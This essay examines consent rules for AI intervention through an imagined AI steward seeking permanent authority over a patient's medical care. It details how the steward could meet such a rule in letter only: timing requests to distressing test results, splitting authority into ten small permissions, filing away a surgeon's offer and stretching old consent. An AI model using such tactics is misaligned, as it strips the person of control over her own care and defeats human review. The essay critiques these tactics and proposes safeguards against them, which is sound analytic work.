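# Consent requirements for AI intervention, and how they can be met in letter only

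## What a consent requirement is for, and why a capable AI strains it

A consent requirement forbids an act that affects a person unless that person agrees to it. Such rules govern surgery, medical research, sex, the use of other people's property and, in many political theories, the authority of the state. Medicine has the most developed version. For most of medicine's history, patients did what their doctors decided, and one ancient Hippocratic text advised physicians to conceal most things from the patient. That changed over the twentieth century. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on human beings, declared the voluntary consent of the research subject essential, and since the 1970s bioethicists have worked out in detail what makes consent valid.

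A similar rule for AI systems would let a system intervene in someone's life only if that person agrees. But existing consent rules assume that whoever asks for consent can't choose the answer. A doctor can pressure or mislead a patient, but only to a limited extent. An AI that predicts people's answers well, and can shape them, might get people to agree to almost anything while meeting every formal requirement for consent.

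### How a yes changes what is permissible

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as A agreeing to B's doing something to A, under a certain description. A man who lets a physician touch him as part of a cancer examination has consented to that touch for the examination, but not for every purpose. In *Autonomy, consent and the "non-ideal" case*, Lillehammer imagines letting a student take "some" of his books. A student who takes them all has gone beyond what Lillehammer agreed to, even though "some" is consistent with "all" in formal logic.

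Consent removes a prohibition, but only on the act as it was described. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, likens this to magic, because a person creates rights for others merely by deciding to. Consent turns a trespass into a dinner party, a theft into a gift, a battery into a football tackle and a kidnapping into a Sunday drive. The philosopher David Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, adds a robbery to Hurd's examples. The victim hands over his wallet, perhaps with enthusiasm, but the robber acquires no right to it, so saying yes is evidently not enough to give someone a right.

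A's consent has force only if it is informed, voluntary and given with capacity. It is informed if A has received and understood the relevant facts, and voluntary if no threat or comparable pressure produced it. A has capacity if A can understand, weigh and communicate a decision well enough for the answer to count. (The usual British test, as Lillehammer reports it, adds that A must be able to retain the information long enough to decide.) These conditions have no sharp boundaries. For most philosophers, coercion takes a grave threat, one that would leave the person who refuses far below her present position or the position she is entitled to, but medical practice treats even a threat of slight pain as enough to invalidate consent.

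A valid refusal has to meet much weaker conditions than valid consent. If a patient refuses a safe, useful and urgent operation because she has misunderstood a medical fact, her refusal is uninformed, but current practice still forbids doctors from strapping her to the bed and operating. The consent requirement gives her a veto, which she is allowed to use badly.

People can check compliance with a consent rule only by what they can observe, such as a signature, a spoken yes, or an arm held out for the needle. But much of what gives the yes its force is in A's head. Hurd holds that consent, at least prima facie, is a state of mind and requires no observable conduct at all. Even if one rejects that view, the outward sign can be present without the understanding and freedom that should lie behind it, and anybody who wants to get round a consent rule will exploit this.

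Writers also use the word "consent" for agreement that nobody has given. Actual consent is agreement that the person gives. Hypothetical consent is agreement the person would give if asked under stated conditions, such as being conscious or knowing a certain fact. Idealized consent is agreement that an improved version of the person would give, for example one who is fully informed, rational and reflective. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) opens with an unconscious patient who would surely accept a blood transfusion if she were awake, and a citizen who would accept the state's authority if he were rational. Consent is hypothetical in both cases, and the citizen's is also idealized.

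### Ana, the steward and the rule

This report uses one imagined case throughout. Ana is an adult with full capacity. The steward is a capable AI that keeps her medical records, talks with her most days and predicts her reactions well. It seeks permanent authority over her medical decisions: which drugs she takes, whether she has an operation, and when treatment stops. A rule allows it to take this authority "only with her informed, voluntary consent, confirmed by a comprehension check and repeated after 14 days". A comprehension check tests whether a person understands what she is agreeing to.

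Suppose the steward has noticed that Ana can hardly refuse anything on days when she gets frightening test results. It waits for such a day and explains the proposal accurately. She passes the check and says yes. It has also booked her next test so that the results arrive 14 days later, when it asks again and she says yes again. The steward never told her anything false or threatened her, but she would have refused on any other day.

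Letter-only compliance means passing every stated test of a consent requirement while defeating its purpose. People do this to each other too, and the request itself can be the manipulation. Lillehammer describes a generous person who is anxious about saying no, and acquaintances who notice this and use their requests to dominate her.

The rule requires consent to be voluntary, and Ana's may not have been. But no step in the procedure tests for this, and the standard account of coercion doesn't settle the question, because the steward made no threat. To explain what went wrong, we need to know what the consent requirement is for, which the rule doesn't state.

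### Which reasons survive if the steward knows better

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers seven justifications for requiring informed consent and the difficulties with each. Four of them matter most for Ana: protection, autonomy, the prevention of abuse, and non-domination. Discussions of these justifications usually assume an ordinary doctor. Here we assume instead, for the sake of argument, that the steward knows what is good for Ana better than she does.

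Protection is the reason for requiring consent that weakens most if we suppose that the AI steward knows better than the patient. Bioethicists usually argue, in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, that patients are normally the best judges of their own good and care about it more than the doctor does, so a power to refuse shields them from neglectful or overconfident professionals. That argument relies on the patient being the better judge, which the supposition denies. The encyclopedia describes patients who refuse a treatment when reliable algorithms or language models predict that people like them will be glad to have had it. If the only aim were to protect the patient's health and welfare, it is hard to see why anyone should heed the refusal. A narrower protective reason remains, because somebody has to establish that the steward knows better. The steward's own assurance cannot establish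 this, since a confident but mistaken paternalist would give the same assurance.

Autonomy has been the leading justification in bioethics since the 1970s, and Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, finds it by far the most commonly cited value in recent philosophical work on consent. But writers mean different things by the word. If autonomy matters because running your own life is good for you, then it is part of Ana's welfare, and the steward can weigh it against her blood pressure. The encyclopedia argues that no theory of well-being makes an autonomous choice better for the patient every time. A severe health problem will usually harm her more than a small loss of self-direction. So a steward that knew completely what was good for Ana would sometimes conclude that she was better off not making the decision herself.

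A person's will can also count in another way, which Groll (2012) illustrates with two patients in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*. Bob has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. He understands the procedure and declines it because he does not think it worth the risk. Carl needs the same tube and refuses just as firmly, but he is confused, holds conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor and has never been a competent decision maker. Carl's surrogate may still leave him without the tube, on the ground that forcing it on him would do more harm than good, or that having his own way is part of what makes his life go well. Carl's will is then what Groll terms "substantially decisive", because it determines which option is better for him. Bob's will is "structurally decisive", because it grounds a demand that excludes considerations of his good from the doctor's deliberation altogether.

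Groll contrasts demands with claims to knowledge. Someone who knows a statement is false gets no reason to believe it from hearing it asserted, but may have a reason to obey a demand even while knowing that obeying will do no good. If that is right, the steward's superior knowledge makes the steward a better authority on what is good for Ana but does not change her standing to make demands about her own body.

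Groll's view also implies that a doctor can do what Bob wants, because Bob wants it, and still disrespect him by treating his refusal as a heavily weighted factor in calculating his welfare. An AI steward built to maximize Ana's welfare, with a large weight on her wishes, might honour her refusals for years. Observers could not tell it apart from a steward that treated her refusals as binding until a case arose in which its calculation favoured overriding her.

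Groll does not think that a right to the last word explains every case. He imagines Eleanor, an employer who bans trans fats from the staff cafeteria purely for her employees' good and against their unanimous wishes, and Zella, who introduces the same ban after her employees petition for it. Neither treats the employees' will as a binding demand, yet Groll thinks only Eleanor does wrong, so something other than authority must explain the difference. Still, he thinks authority explains Bob's case very well, and Ana's medical care is much closer to Bob's feeding tube than to a cafeteria menu.

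Enoch distinguishes two things at stake, sovereignty and nonalienation. Sovereignty is having the last word on a matter, while nonalienation is having it settled in line with one's own deep commitments, whoever settles it. To illustrate sovereignty, he describes his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. None of his deep commitments depends on salt, so he suffers no alienation. But it is his dinner and his body, so if he insists, the decision is his.

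Sovereignty and nonalienation are usually satisfied together, but a steward that knows Ana well can satisfy one without the other. It might work out what her commitments imply about a further round of chemotherapy and act on that without speaking to her. Her care would then fit her values, but she would have had no say in it. This is why Enoch thinks that hypothetical consent can sometimes answer the concern with nonalienation but never the concern with sovereignty. In the abstract of a talk on nudging, Enoch also suggests that a nudge can cause a subtler loss, leaving a person's sovereignty and nonalienation intact but breaking the connection between them. She still has the last word and gets an outcome that suits her, but she no longer gets that outcome *by* having the last word. Ana would arguably lose this connection if the steward steered her into agreeing to care that happened to suit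 her.

Consent rules help prevent assault, deceit, coercion and exploitation. This reason for having them remains almost as strong if we suppose that the party seeking consent knows what is good for Ana, since it may know this and still not act for her good. Preventing abuse cannot be the entire justification, however, because a doctor who finds that her patient has misunderstood a crucial risk ought to explain it again, even if the first explanation was excellent and nobody suspects foul play. A persuasive AI also exposes a weakness in this justification, because a consent rule is much better at stopping someone who bypasses the patient than someone who persuades her to sign.

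Non-domination means that nobody lives under another's arbitrary control. According to the encyclopedia, bioethicists rarely appeal to it, although it is common in political philosophy. On this view, the steward's superior knowledge strengthens the case for a consent requirement, because patients' dependence on those who treat them comes in large part from knowing less. The standard objection is that some doctors are supervised so closely that they could not mistreat anyone with impunity, yet they must still ask for consent. I think this objection, like most of its kind, shows only that non-domination is not the sole reason for requiring consent. It offers little reassurance about a steward that seeks permanent authority under a rule that provides for no supervisor.

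Trust is another of the seven justifications. Some philosophers defend informed consent because violations would damage public confidence in medicine. The encyclopedia objects that consent seems necessary even where the public could never find out. Such cases are rare for human doctors, but they would be common for an AI that could hide its violations. On the trust argument alone, the better the AI hid them, the less consent it would need, which is surely wrong.

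### Kumar's problem

The reasons that remain are mostly reasons for leaving the decision with Ana, but a rule may not be able to ensure that. The AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar (2024), in *Consent across power differentials*, asks how anyone can respect the wishes of a person over whom they have a great deal of control. In his view, the powerful party can manipulate any indicator of such respect, "even inadvertently". His example is a babysitter who knows from experience what the child will notice, feel, ask for and do in different environments, where even a change in the babysitter's manner can make the environment different. Can she give the child any way to choose meaningfully?

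The babysitter can determine the child's answer even when she honestly wants to know whether the child would rather go to the park or stay in. She has to choose whether to ask before lunch or after it, brightly or flatly, with the coats already in her hand or still on their hooks. She knows which of these will get the answer "park", so in choosing how to ask she also chooses the answer, whether or not she means to. If she tossed a coin to decide how to ask, she would no longer influence the answer, but it would depend on the coin rather than on the child. The problem shrinks when the child gives the same answer however she asks. It is worst when the child has no settled view, and Ana may well have none when the steward first raises the idea of taking over her medical decisions.

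Kumar concedes that people's intuitions about consent come mostly from cases in which the powerful party has its own agenda, such as advertising and colonisation. He thinks a hard part of the problem remains even when the powerful party acts out of love. He counts intelligence, speed and knowledge as forms of power, as well as physical force, and the steward would need only those three. He also doubts that respect amounts to asking once and getting agreement, since people need recourse, and room to change their minds and to notice what they could not have anticipated.

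A reader's comment on *Consent across power differentials* notes that powerful people find it hard to avoid being surrounded by sycophants, even when they sincerely do not want them, because sycophants respond to the wish for candour by learning not to seem sycophantic. An AI steward could easily treat extra tests in a consent rule the same way, as more constraints to satisfy while getting a yes.

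Another commenter rejects Kumar's starting point, arguing that consent presupposes that nobody is better placed than the person herself to decide what is good for her. He thinks this is nearly always true between adult humans but would be false between a human and a benevolent superintelligence. He would want such a system to keep him away from dangers too complex for him to judge, much as a babysitter distracts a baby before it gets into trouble. He thinks the weaker party should get the choice when she can understand the alternatives and wants to decide, but that giving her the choice will often be impractical and undesirable.

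A related comment cites a scheme by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in which concern for someone's welfare mainly suits dealings with the much less capable, and respect for their agency suits dealings with rough equals. Kumar replied that he was very wary of the first half of this, "basically because of paternalism". There is a good case for his wariness. Under the scheme, Ana would lose her claim to decide because the steward had become more capable, even if nothing about her had changed.

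The objection also seems to confuse lacking capacity with being less capable than someone else. A baby lacks capacity, but Ana has it and does not lose it when a cleverer party arrives, because capacity depends on meeting a threshold, not on outperforming others. Otherwise, patients would lose their veto whenever a specialist knew more than they did. It is also not obvious that consent assumes, as the commenter says, that people are the best judges of their own interests. Lillehammer points out that people are asked for consent even when no one regards them as reliable judges of their interests, as with patients who have dementia or addiction. Among his reasons for asking them are that it may help them recover the ability to decide or slow its loss, and that failing to ask may express disrespect. The best-judge assumption supports the protective reason for consent, which already faced problems.

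The commenter has a stronger argument about dangers that nobody could explain to Ana. If she cannot understand a choice, she cannot give informed consent to it, and a rule that requires informed consent will leave her untreated or guessing. The natural remedy is for her to hand such choices to someone who does understand them. But only she can agree to hand them over, and that agreement is what the steward is asking for. Kumar's problem then applies to that agreement, where more depends on a single answer.

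Kumar offers no complete solution. He wonders whether the only true one is to remove the difference in power, so far as that is possible, and he leaves open that people's wishes may not be solid enough to serve as the thing one respects. A drafter who has to write a rule for Ana now can at least repair the silence about purpose. The rule might read:

*The steward may take authority over Ana's medical decisions only with her informed, voluntary consent, confirmed by a comprehension check and repeated after 14 days. These tests exist so that Ana has the last word on her care. A yes that the steward obtained by taking the last word from her does not count, whichever tests it passed.*

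With the new sentences, whoever reviews the steward's conduct knows what to look for and has grounds to reject the approval it obtained on the days of the frightening results. The sentences add no test that the steward could rehearse for. They are also hard to reconcile with the request itself, because if the authority is permanent, Ana has the final say only once.

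## Specify which acts need consent and how far a yes reaches

Ana's rule applies when the steward takes "authority over Ana's medical decisions", but it doesn't define which acts count as taking authority or how much a yes from Ana permits. A reminder to take a pill surely needs no comprehension check, and making the final decision on chemotherapy surely does, but most of what the steward does falls between the two. Wherever the drafter draws the line, a steward that wants authority has a reason to look for acts just on the permitted side of it.

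### A robot that acts only on informed consent

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski has sketched a machine that acts only with consent. He starts by imagining a golem that hates every moment of its existence but sincerely believes that it loves life. Someone who cared only about the golem's true preferences might kill it, while someone who respected its autonomy might talk with it about what it wants but would not try to convince it that it wants to die. Demski wanted a machine that respects autonomy in this way, as an alternative to value learning, in which an AI works out what people value and then optimizes for that.

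His machine is a household robot that does nothing until it is confident that its owner wants something done and understands what will follow. It needs no permission to sit in the house, because the owner put it there, but it does need permission to watch her. Since it has to watch her to find out what she consents to, its packaging carries prominent warnings. If it infers that she has not understood them, it may shut itself off. It then waits until it is confident that she has read the instruction booklet. Even after that, it may not ask what a command means unless she has agreed to discuss her commands. If she skips this step, the robot will often do nothing and give no explanation.

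Suppose the owner invites the robot to discuss how they can work together. It may then ask what she likes and where she struggles, and suggest tasks. Questions about her private life would be the most useful, but she would not expect them from that invitation. Even asking whether a topic is off limits may intrude, and the robot has to be careful about what it infers from things she reveals by accident. By this standard, the steward went wrong well before it asked Ana for anything, because it needed her consent to find out on which days she can hardly refuse.

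A stricter designer might let the robot act only on explicit consent, which Demski calls "so impractical as to border on meaninglessness". A robot that knows its owner takes cream in her coffee should add the cream without asking, but under a strict rule she would have to approve each movement of its arm. He also doesn't think words deserve a special position. A glance can convey consent between people who know each other well, and a yes spoken under duress doesn't count as consent.

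The best argument for explicit consent is that it reduces misunderstanding. Demski would get much the same benefit by requiring more confidence for more important acts. A fair guess is enough for the cream, but for anything important the robot would in practice need an explicit statement to be confident enough. He concedes that measuring importance raises its own safety problems.

Medical practice already works roughly like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a busy nurse doesn't have to explain the remote and minor risks of a needle prick at length, but may not hold down a patient who refuses or exploit the patient's ignorance. A full consent procedure becomes more necessary as the intervention's risk and impact grow, as the values at stake become more controversial, and as the body part involved becomes more private. It is also more necessary when the practitioner has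 a conflict of interest and no supervisor. The steward wants the authority it is asking for and nobody supervises it, so it should need robust consent even for fairly modest acts.

Explicit consent can also be worthless. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, describes the doctrine of "notice and choice", under which a company counts as respecting people's privacy if it discloses what it does with their data and asks them to agree. The doctrine spread because it is easy to implement, but people accept whatever terms they see because the terms are complex and they can't negotiate them. A reader of Demski's proposal made the same point about cookie banners. Singh describes the goal well as consent that is "explicit yet not tedious", but leaves the method to future research.

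### What a yes covers when nobody spelled it out

Side effects are the hardest case for Demski's robot. Its owner sends it to buy bananas. Its walk to the shop disturbs the air, and months later, through causes nobody could trace, different hurricanes destroy different cities. The owner knew nothing of this, yet her consent to the errand still seems valid. Now suppose the robot chooses its steps so that the hurricanes strike where they will cause an economic collapse. It still brings her the bananas she asked for, but it would need her separate consent to the collapse.

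Both walks have enormous effects that she did not foresee. For Demski, they differ because the second foreseeably changes something important in a way she had no reason to expect, while the first only randomly changes the weather. Consent covers expected consequences, so a consent rule needs some measure of how far a result departs from what the person expected. A similar difficulty arises with impact measures, which are proposed ways to quantify how much an AI changes the world so that designers can penalize excessive change.

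Demski has no formula, but he roughly defines informed consent as wanting what the AI is going to do and understanding what will follow from it. A person consents to a range of possible plans, some more likely than others, so the robot's owner can agree to "buying bananas" without choosing a route. Improbability alone can't put a plan outside the owner's consent, because any exact sequence of footsteps is improbable. The ruinous walk is different because the robot chose it for an effect that its owner did not expect. The steward did something similar when it booked Ana's test so that the results would arrive on the fourteenth day.

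To apply the definition, the robot must infer what its owner believes, for the "informed" part, and what she wants, for the "consent" part. People are inconsistent about both. Demski admits that his approach probably meets all the conceptual difficulties of value learning, "if not more". (He also leaves open how a machine whose acts affect everybody could get everybody's consent.)

One commenter asked what the proposal would add in that case. The commenter reasoned that an AI that had learned people's values properly would respect their autonomy if they valued it, and asked why anyone should impose autonomy on them if they didn't. Demski answered that respect for autonomy is a useful safeguard in case the AI learns their values badly. An AI that scores itself on satisfying people's preferences can raise its score by changing those preferences. This usually involves fooling someone, and a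 consent requirement would rule it out regardless of the score.

Another comment, more troubling for anyone drafting a consent rule, compares the proposal with corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown. A somewhat corrigible AI would want to become more so, because the people it serves would prefer that. Consent looks more like a limit imposed on the AI from outside, and it gives the AI no reason to comply better. An AI limited in this way might well do only what the wording of the requirement forces it to do, and so comply in letter only.

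Philosophers also ask how far a yes reaches, and Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* sets out three answers. Suppose a woman lends a friend her summer house, and the friend wants to bring a dog. On one view, her consent covers whatever she intended to permit. On another, the friend must also have understood her to be permitting it. Dougherty defends a third view, on which her consent covers the dog if the evidence sufficiently supports reading her that way, including any evidence the friend had a duty to gather. How much evidence is sufficient depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be, much as Demski's robot needs more confidence for more important acts.

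Dougherty's view has an odd consequence, which *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa, 2022) illustrates with a patient who agrees to a procedure in faltering English. The doctor can't tell whether the patient means to allow a biopsy, so on Dougherty's view the consent doesn't yet cover one. If the doctor then studies how the patient speaks and becomes sure that he meant to allow it, the consent now covers the biopsy, although the patient has done nothing more. Ichikawa thinks the patient either consented to it or didn't when he spoke, and that the doctor has a separate duty to check.

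On both views, the steward should check before acting. If it doesn't, it has no consent on Dougherty's view, while on Ichikawa's it may have been reckless and still have Ana's consent, so it could keep authority it had only guessed it had. The drafter should side with Dougherty on this point and treat an unclear yes as no permission. But Dougherty's view would also let the steward expand a permission by doing more research on Ana, which it can do endlessly without speaking to her. Woodard makes a different objection, that the view gives little guidance because people must weigh conventions, context, personality and the burden of asking, and the two parties will often weigh them differently.

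### Specific, broad and standing consent

A drafter can avoid some of these disputes by saying what kind of consent the rule requires. Specific consent covers one named act or purpose. Broad consent covers a whole kind of act, including acts nobody has thought of yet. Standing consent stays in force for future acts until the person withdraws it, and may be narrow ("renew this prescription every month") or broad.

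Biobanks, which store blood and tissue for research, have tried most forms of consent. *Dynamic consent* recounts how they moved from specific to broad consent because nobody could predict which studies would later need the samples. But De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues found in *The moral concerns of biobank donors* (2016) that most people who give broad consent do not intend it to be unlimited. In their 2014 survey of a nationally representative sample of Americans, respondents read about an imaginary biobank and correctly answered an average of 5.1 out of 6 comprehension questions. Of the 1,593 respondents in the analysis, 68% agreed to let the biobank use their samples in any research it allowed, without asking them again.

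The researchers then asked whether respondents would still agree if the biobank might use their samples for each of seven named purposes. Willingness fell to 49.5% for research on safer abortion methods, 55.2% for commercial patents and 56.5% for vaccines against new biological weapons. It fell for every purpose except stem cells carrying the donor's genetic code. Of the 1,083 people who had first agreed to any research, 70.4% refused at least one purpose. The researchers picked purposes that others had already identified as morally troubling, so ordinary studies would presumably provoke fewer refusals. Still, these respondents had mostly understood what they read, and their agreement did not extend to every use it appeared to cover.

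De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Public’s Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent*, used the same survey to compare five policies.

| Policy | What the donor controls | Found it unacceptable | Called it the worst of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket consent | Whether to donate, but no later use | 43.6% | 37.8% |
| Blanket consent with a warning | The same, after a warning that some research may raise moral concerns | 28.1% | 4.2% |
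| Blanket consent with withdrawal | Whether to pull out after seeing current projects | 29.2% | 6.2% |
| Blanket consent with limits | Which listed types of research to rule out in advance | 34.9% | 6.8% |
| Study-by-study consent | Each use | 43.0% | 45.0% |

Respondents disliked being asked every time about as much as never being asked again. They had read that contacting donors for each study would be expensive and tiresome and might make many studies impossible, which may have influenced their answers. The warning gives donors no more control over later uses than blanket consent does, yet far fewer people found it unacceptable. This should worry a drafter, because a steward could make a sweeping request more palatable by adding one sentence.

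Several proposals combine a broad yes with later notices. In *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts*, an app would tell patients which studies use their data and let them withdraw from one study or from all. *Expanding the boundaries of previously obtained informed consent in research* suggests emailing people about each use, with an opt-out link, partly because people tire of repeated requests. *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research* reports that its working group did not think the evidence for such schemes strong enough to recommend them widely. The group expected researchers simply to avoid cell lines whose donors could change their preferences. Ana would have a further problem, because her silence would count as permission and the notices would be written by the steward, which knows which messages she reads.

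European data protection law takes a narrower approach. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) write in *Can AI be Consentful?* that the General Data Protection Regulation requires consent to be specific, with separate agreement for each purpose, and lets people withdraw it at any time. They doubt that this works for generative AI. If an actor records her voice for audiobooks, the resulting model may be able to make political endorsements in that voice, and once a developer has trained a model on someone's data, removing its influence is difficult or impossible. A simpler weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as one purpose, and the steward would presumably propose one as broad as "Ana's health".

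### Redescription, splitting and stretching

A steward can avoid asking for consent by describing an act as something that doesn't require it. Suppose a surgeon writes to offer Ana a hip operation, and the steward that handles her post files the letter under "no action needed" until the offer lapses. The steward can describe this as filing, which is too trivial to need consent, but it has also turned down an operation, which is exactly the kind of act the consent rule is meant to cover. Both descriptions are true, so requiring the steward to be honest does not determine which one applies. Somebody other than the steward should classify the act, based on what it changes for Ana.

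That repair does nothing about splitting, in which every act really is small. Over a year, the steward asks Ana for ten permissions and explains each one truthfully:

1. Renew her repeat prescriptions.
2. Swap a drug for an equivalent one if it disagrees with her.
3. Adjust doses within the range her doctor has set.
4. Book, move and cancel her appointments.
5. Read her test results first and pass on those that need her attention.
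6. Answer routine messages from her doctors.
7. Choose which specialist she sees.
8. Fill in her hospital forms.
9. Go ahead with its own recommendation if she has not replied within 48 hours.
10. Hold back questions on days when she is too unwell for them.

Many busy people would agree to all ten permissions. When a surgeon asks whether Ana wants an operation, the message goes to the steward, which has seen the scan and decided that it did not need her attention. The steward recommends against operating. It is supposed to ask her first, but it judges her too unwell for questions this week. After 48 hours without a reply, its recommendation stands and it declines on her behalf. It can stop a course of treatment in the same way, by cancelling the appointments. The first three permissions cover routine changes to her drugs, and the last two cover any others. The surgeon would ask Ana in person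 only if the steward favoured an operation, and even then she would know only what the steward had passed on.

A drafter might respond by scoring each permission and keeping a running total. Write *I*(*S*) for the amount of authority that a set of permissions *S* transfers to the steward. With permission 9 alone, Ana keeps the last word as long as she answers her messages. Permission 10 alone only delays things. With both, the steward can prevent her from answering and then act because she didn't answer, so

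*I*({9, 10}) > *I*({9}) + *I*({10}).

Adding up separate scores doesn't show the difference. The reviewer has to consider all the permissions together, work out which decisions Ana can still make, and compare that with her position before the first permission. If the count restarted each January, the steward could get around the review by spacing out its requests.

Suppose the tenth request triggers a review and Ana refuses it. The steward still has the nine permissions she already gave, and may need only a slightly different tenth to get the same combined effect. So it has to ask her about that combined effect, and her refusal has to cancel enough of the earlier permissions to restore her control.

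It might seem unfair to treat a string of welcome favours as a seizure of power, since people normally come to trust an assistant through small permissions. But the clause prohibits nothing that Ana wants. It makes the steward tell her what the permissions add up to and ask whether she agrees to that. It should apply whether or not the steward planned the total, because an assistant that only wanted to be useful could collect the same ten. (Ten requests for the same permission are another matter, and call for a limit on asking.)

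Old consent can also be treated as covering new acts. Starting in 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai, a tribe in the Grand Canyon with a high rate of diabetes. According to *Perspective Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*, about 400 members signed a form permitting study of "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", believing this meant diabetes. The researchers did not find the genetic link they were looking for, and the samples were later used to study mental health, alcoholism and the tribe's migration. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, found out about this at a dissertation presentation in 2003.

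*Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* adds that the university's review board had approved research on schizophrenia as well as diabetes. The tribe sued in 2004, and in a 2010 settlement it received money and got its samples back. Sources disagree about whether members signed a consent form. *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* reports that the researchers sought no written informed consent and mentioned only diabetes. If members did sign the form, its wording covers schizophrenia, but migration is hard to fit under it. Either way, they had agreed on the basis of conversations about diabetes.

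Ana could lose control of her care in the same way. Before a knee operation, she tells the steward to "look after my treatment until I'm better", meaning two weeks of painkillers. Two years later her knee still aches, and the steward cites her words as permission to start her on a blood pressure drug. By then it also has plenty of evidence that she tends to accept its suggestions. The rule should fix the scope of a yes when Ana gives it, so that evidence gathered later doesn't count. If the steward has since learned that she would probably agree, it can ask her.

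The amended rule keeps the earlier wording, including the statement that its tests exist to give Ana the last word, and adds a second paragraph:

*The steward needs this consent for any act or permission that, combined with all those before it, would let the steward settle a question about her drugs, an operation or the end of treatment without her. An independent reviewer decides whether this is so by looking at what changes for Ana, whatever the steward calls the act. The steward must ask her about the combined effect, and if she refuses, it gives up enough earlier permissions to leave her the last word. A yes covers only what Ana expected it to cover when she gave it. If that is unclear, the steward has no permission and must ask again.*

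The reviewer will need a record of what Ana expected when she agreed. The steward keeps her medical records, so somebody else should keep this one.

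## Decide whether a predicted yes can replace a spoken one

A steward that knows Ana well might claim that it needs no record of her words because it can predict what she would have said. The rule so far requires "her informed, voluntary consent" but leaves open whether an accurate prediction of that consent is enough.

People act on such forecasts all the time. If a stranger is asleep on a train at the last stop, you can tap her on the shoulder because she would surely want you to. Enoch begins with three cases where more is at stake. Two of them, mentioned earlier, are the unconscious patient who needs a transfusion and the citizen who never agreed to the state's authority. In the third, a man is about to walk onto a bridge he doesn't know is unstable. You can't warn him because you share no language and the interpreter hasn't arrived, so you hold him back by force. In all three cases,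 the act can seem permissible because the person would have agreed to it.

That "would have" depends on a different condition in each case. The patient would agree if she were conscious, the man if he knew about the bridge, and the citizen if he were rational. Waking the patient changes none of her values, and informing the man changes one belief, but making the citizen rational could change almost anything about him. The patient is also silent, while the man is trying to get free.

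### Two objections to imagined consent

The best-known objection is in the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *The Original Position*, a 1973 critique of John Rawls. Rawls had defended two principles of justice on the ground that people would choose them if they did not know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin answered that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose two people are halfway through a hand of poker when they find that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, and the other, who is about to win, refuses. He would probably have agreed to throw in such a hand if asked before the game. But this only shows that throwing it in is fair and sensible, and an agreement he never made adds nothing to its fairness.

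In another of Dworkin's examples, he would have accepted a rule only because he badly wanted to play and would have given in if the others insisted. In that case he is lucky that nobody raised it. In a further example, he owns a painting that he would have sold for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable. A court could not fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because of what he would have said on Monday. So even if Ana would have agreed on a bad day, or before she learned something important, that may not justify the steward's action.

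Enoch explains the objection in terms of powers. To consent is to use a power, and a power that nobody uses has no effect. Hypothetical consent therefore seems useless, because nobody has used the power to consent.

Enoch calls the other objection the transitivity argument. It allows that an imagined yes may be good evidence, but concludes that the yes justifies nothing. For the unconscious patient, it runs as follows:

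1. The transfusion is permissible because she would consent to it.
2. She would consent because of certain underlying reasons: she wants to live, and there are people and projects she cares about.
3. If A holds because of B, and B holds because of C, then A holds because of C.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of the underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

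If the argument succeeds, the doctor can ignore consent and consider the patient's reasons for living directly. Together, the two objections are hard for a defender of hypothetical consent to answer. If hypothetical consent matters because it engages the person's will, Dworkin can reply that she never exercised her will, and if it matters because it reveals her reasons, then those reasons provide all the justification.

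### What hypothetical consent can still do

Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, defends hypothetical consent but agrees with Dworkin that it can't make an obligation enforceable. Someone who weeds your garden unasked can't demand $25 by proving that you would have agreed to pay it, though he could if you had actually promised him the money. But Stark argues that most theories built on hypothetical consent are meant to show which principles people have reason to accept, not to justify demands like the gardener's. Few people think that the duty not to harm others needlessly binds only those who agreed to it.

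Stark argues that in politics, hypothetical consent can show that a principle is justified, but not that the state may force anyone to obey it. She points out that Rawls based obedience on a natural duty to support just institutions instead. A drafter could use her defence to choose rules for stewards in general, by asking which rules people in Ana's position have reason to accept, but it would give this steward no authority over Ana. Stark notes that a patient who undergoes surgery against her will doesn't undergo it voluntarily, however good her reasons for having it.

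Enoch accepts the transitivity argument as far as step 4 but denies that step 5 follows. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If a biological process requires only that the substance dissolve, its solubility explains the process better than its particular structure does, even though the structure makes it soluble. Hypothetical consent may work the same way. The patient might accept blood because she fears death, obeys doctors blindly, feels a duty to her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible in all of these cases, and impermissible where she would refuse, then the fact that she would accept it matters, not her reason for accepting. The reply works less well for the citizen, because asking what he would accept if he were rational comes close to asking what good reasons there are.

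To answer Dworkin's objection, Enoch asks why actual consent matters and whether hypothetical consent can serve the same purpose. Hypothetical water can't replace real water because people want water to drink. Consent may have several purposes, which Enoch illustrates with two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if awake. One is a Christian Scientist who, in his example, rejects transfusions on religious grounds, and the other is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks doctors may transfuse the patient who fears needles, but he finds it more troubling to transfuse the Christian Scientist.

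Enoch explains this difference by the depth of the commitment. The believer wants to have her conviction and wants it to guide what happens to her, while the frightened man may well wish he could get rid of his fear. Overriding her conviction attacks something close to the core of who she is. A prediction of their answers can't explain the difference, since both would refuse. Rationality and later gratitude can't explain it either, because we can suppose that both would accept the blood if they were fully rational, and that both would wake up glad of the transfusion.

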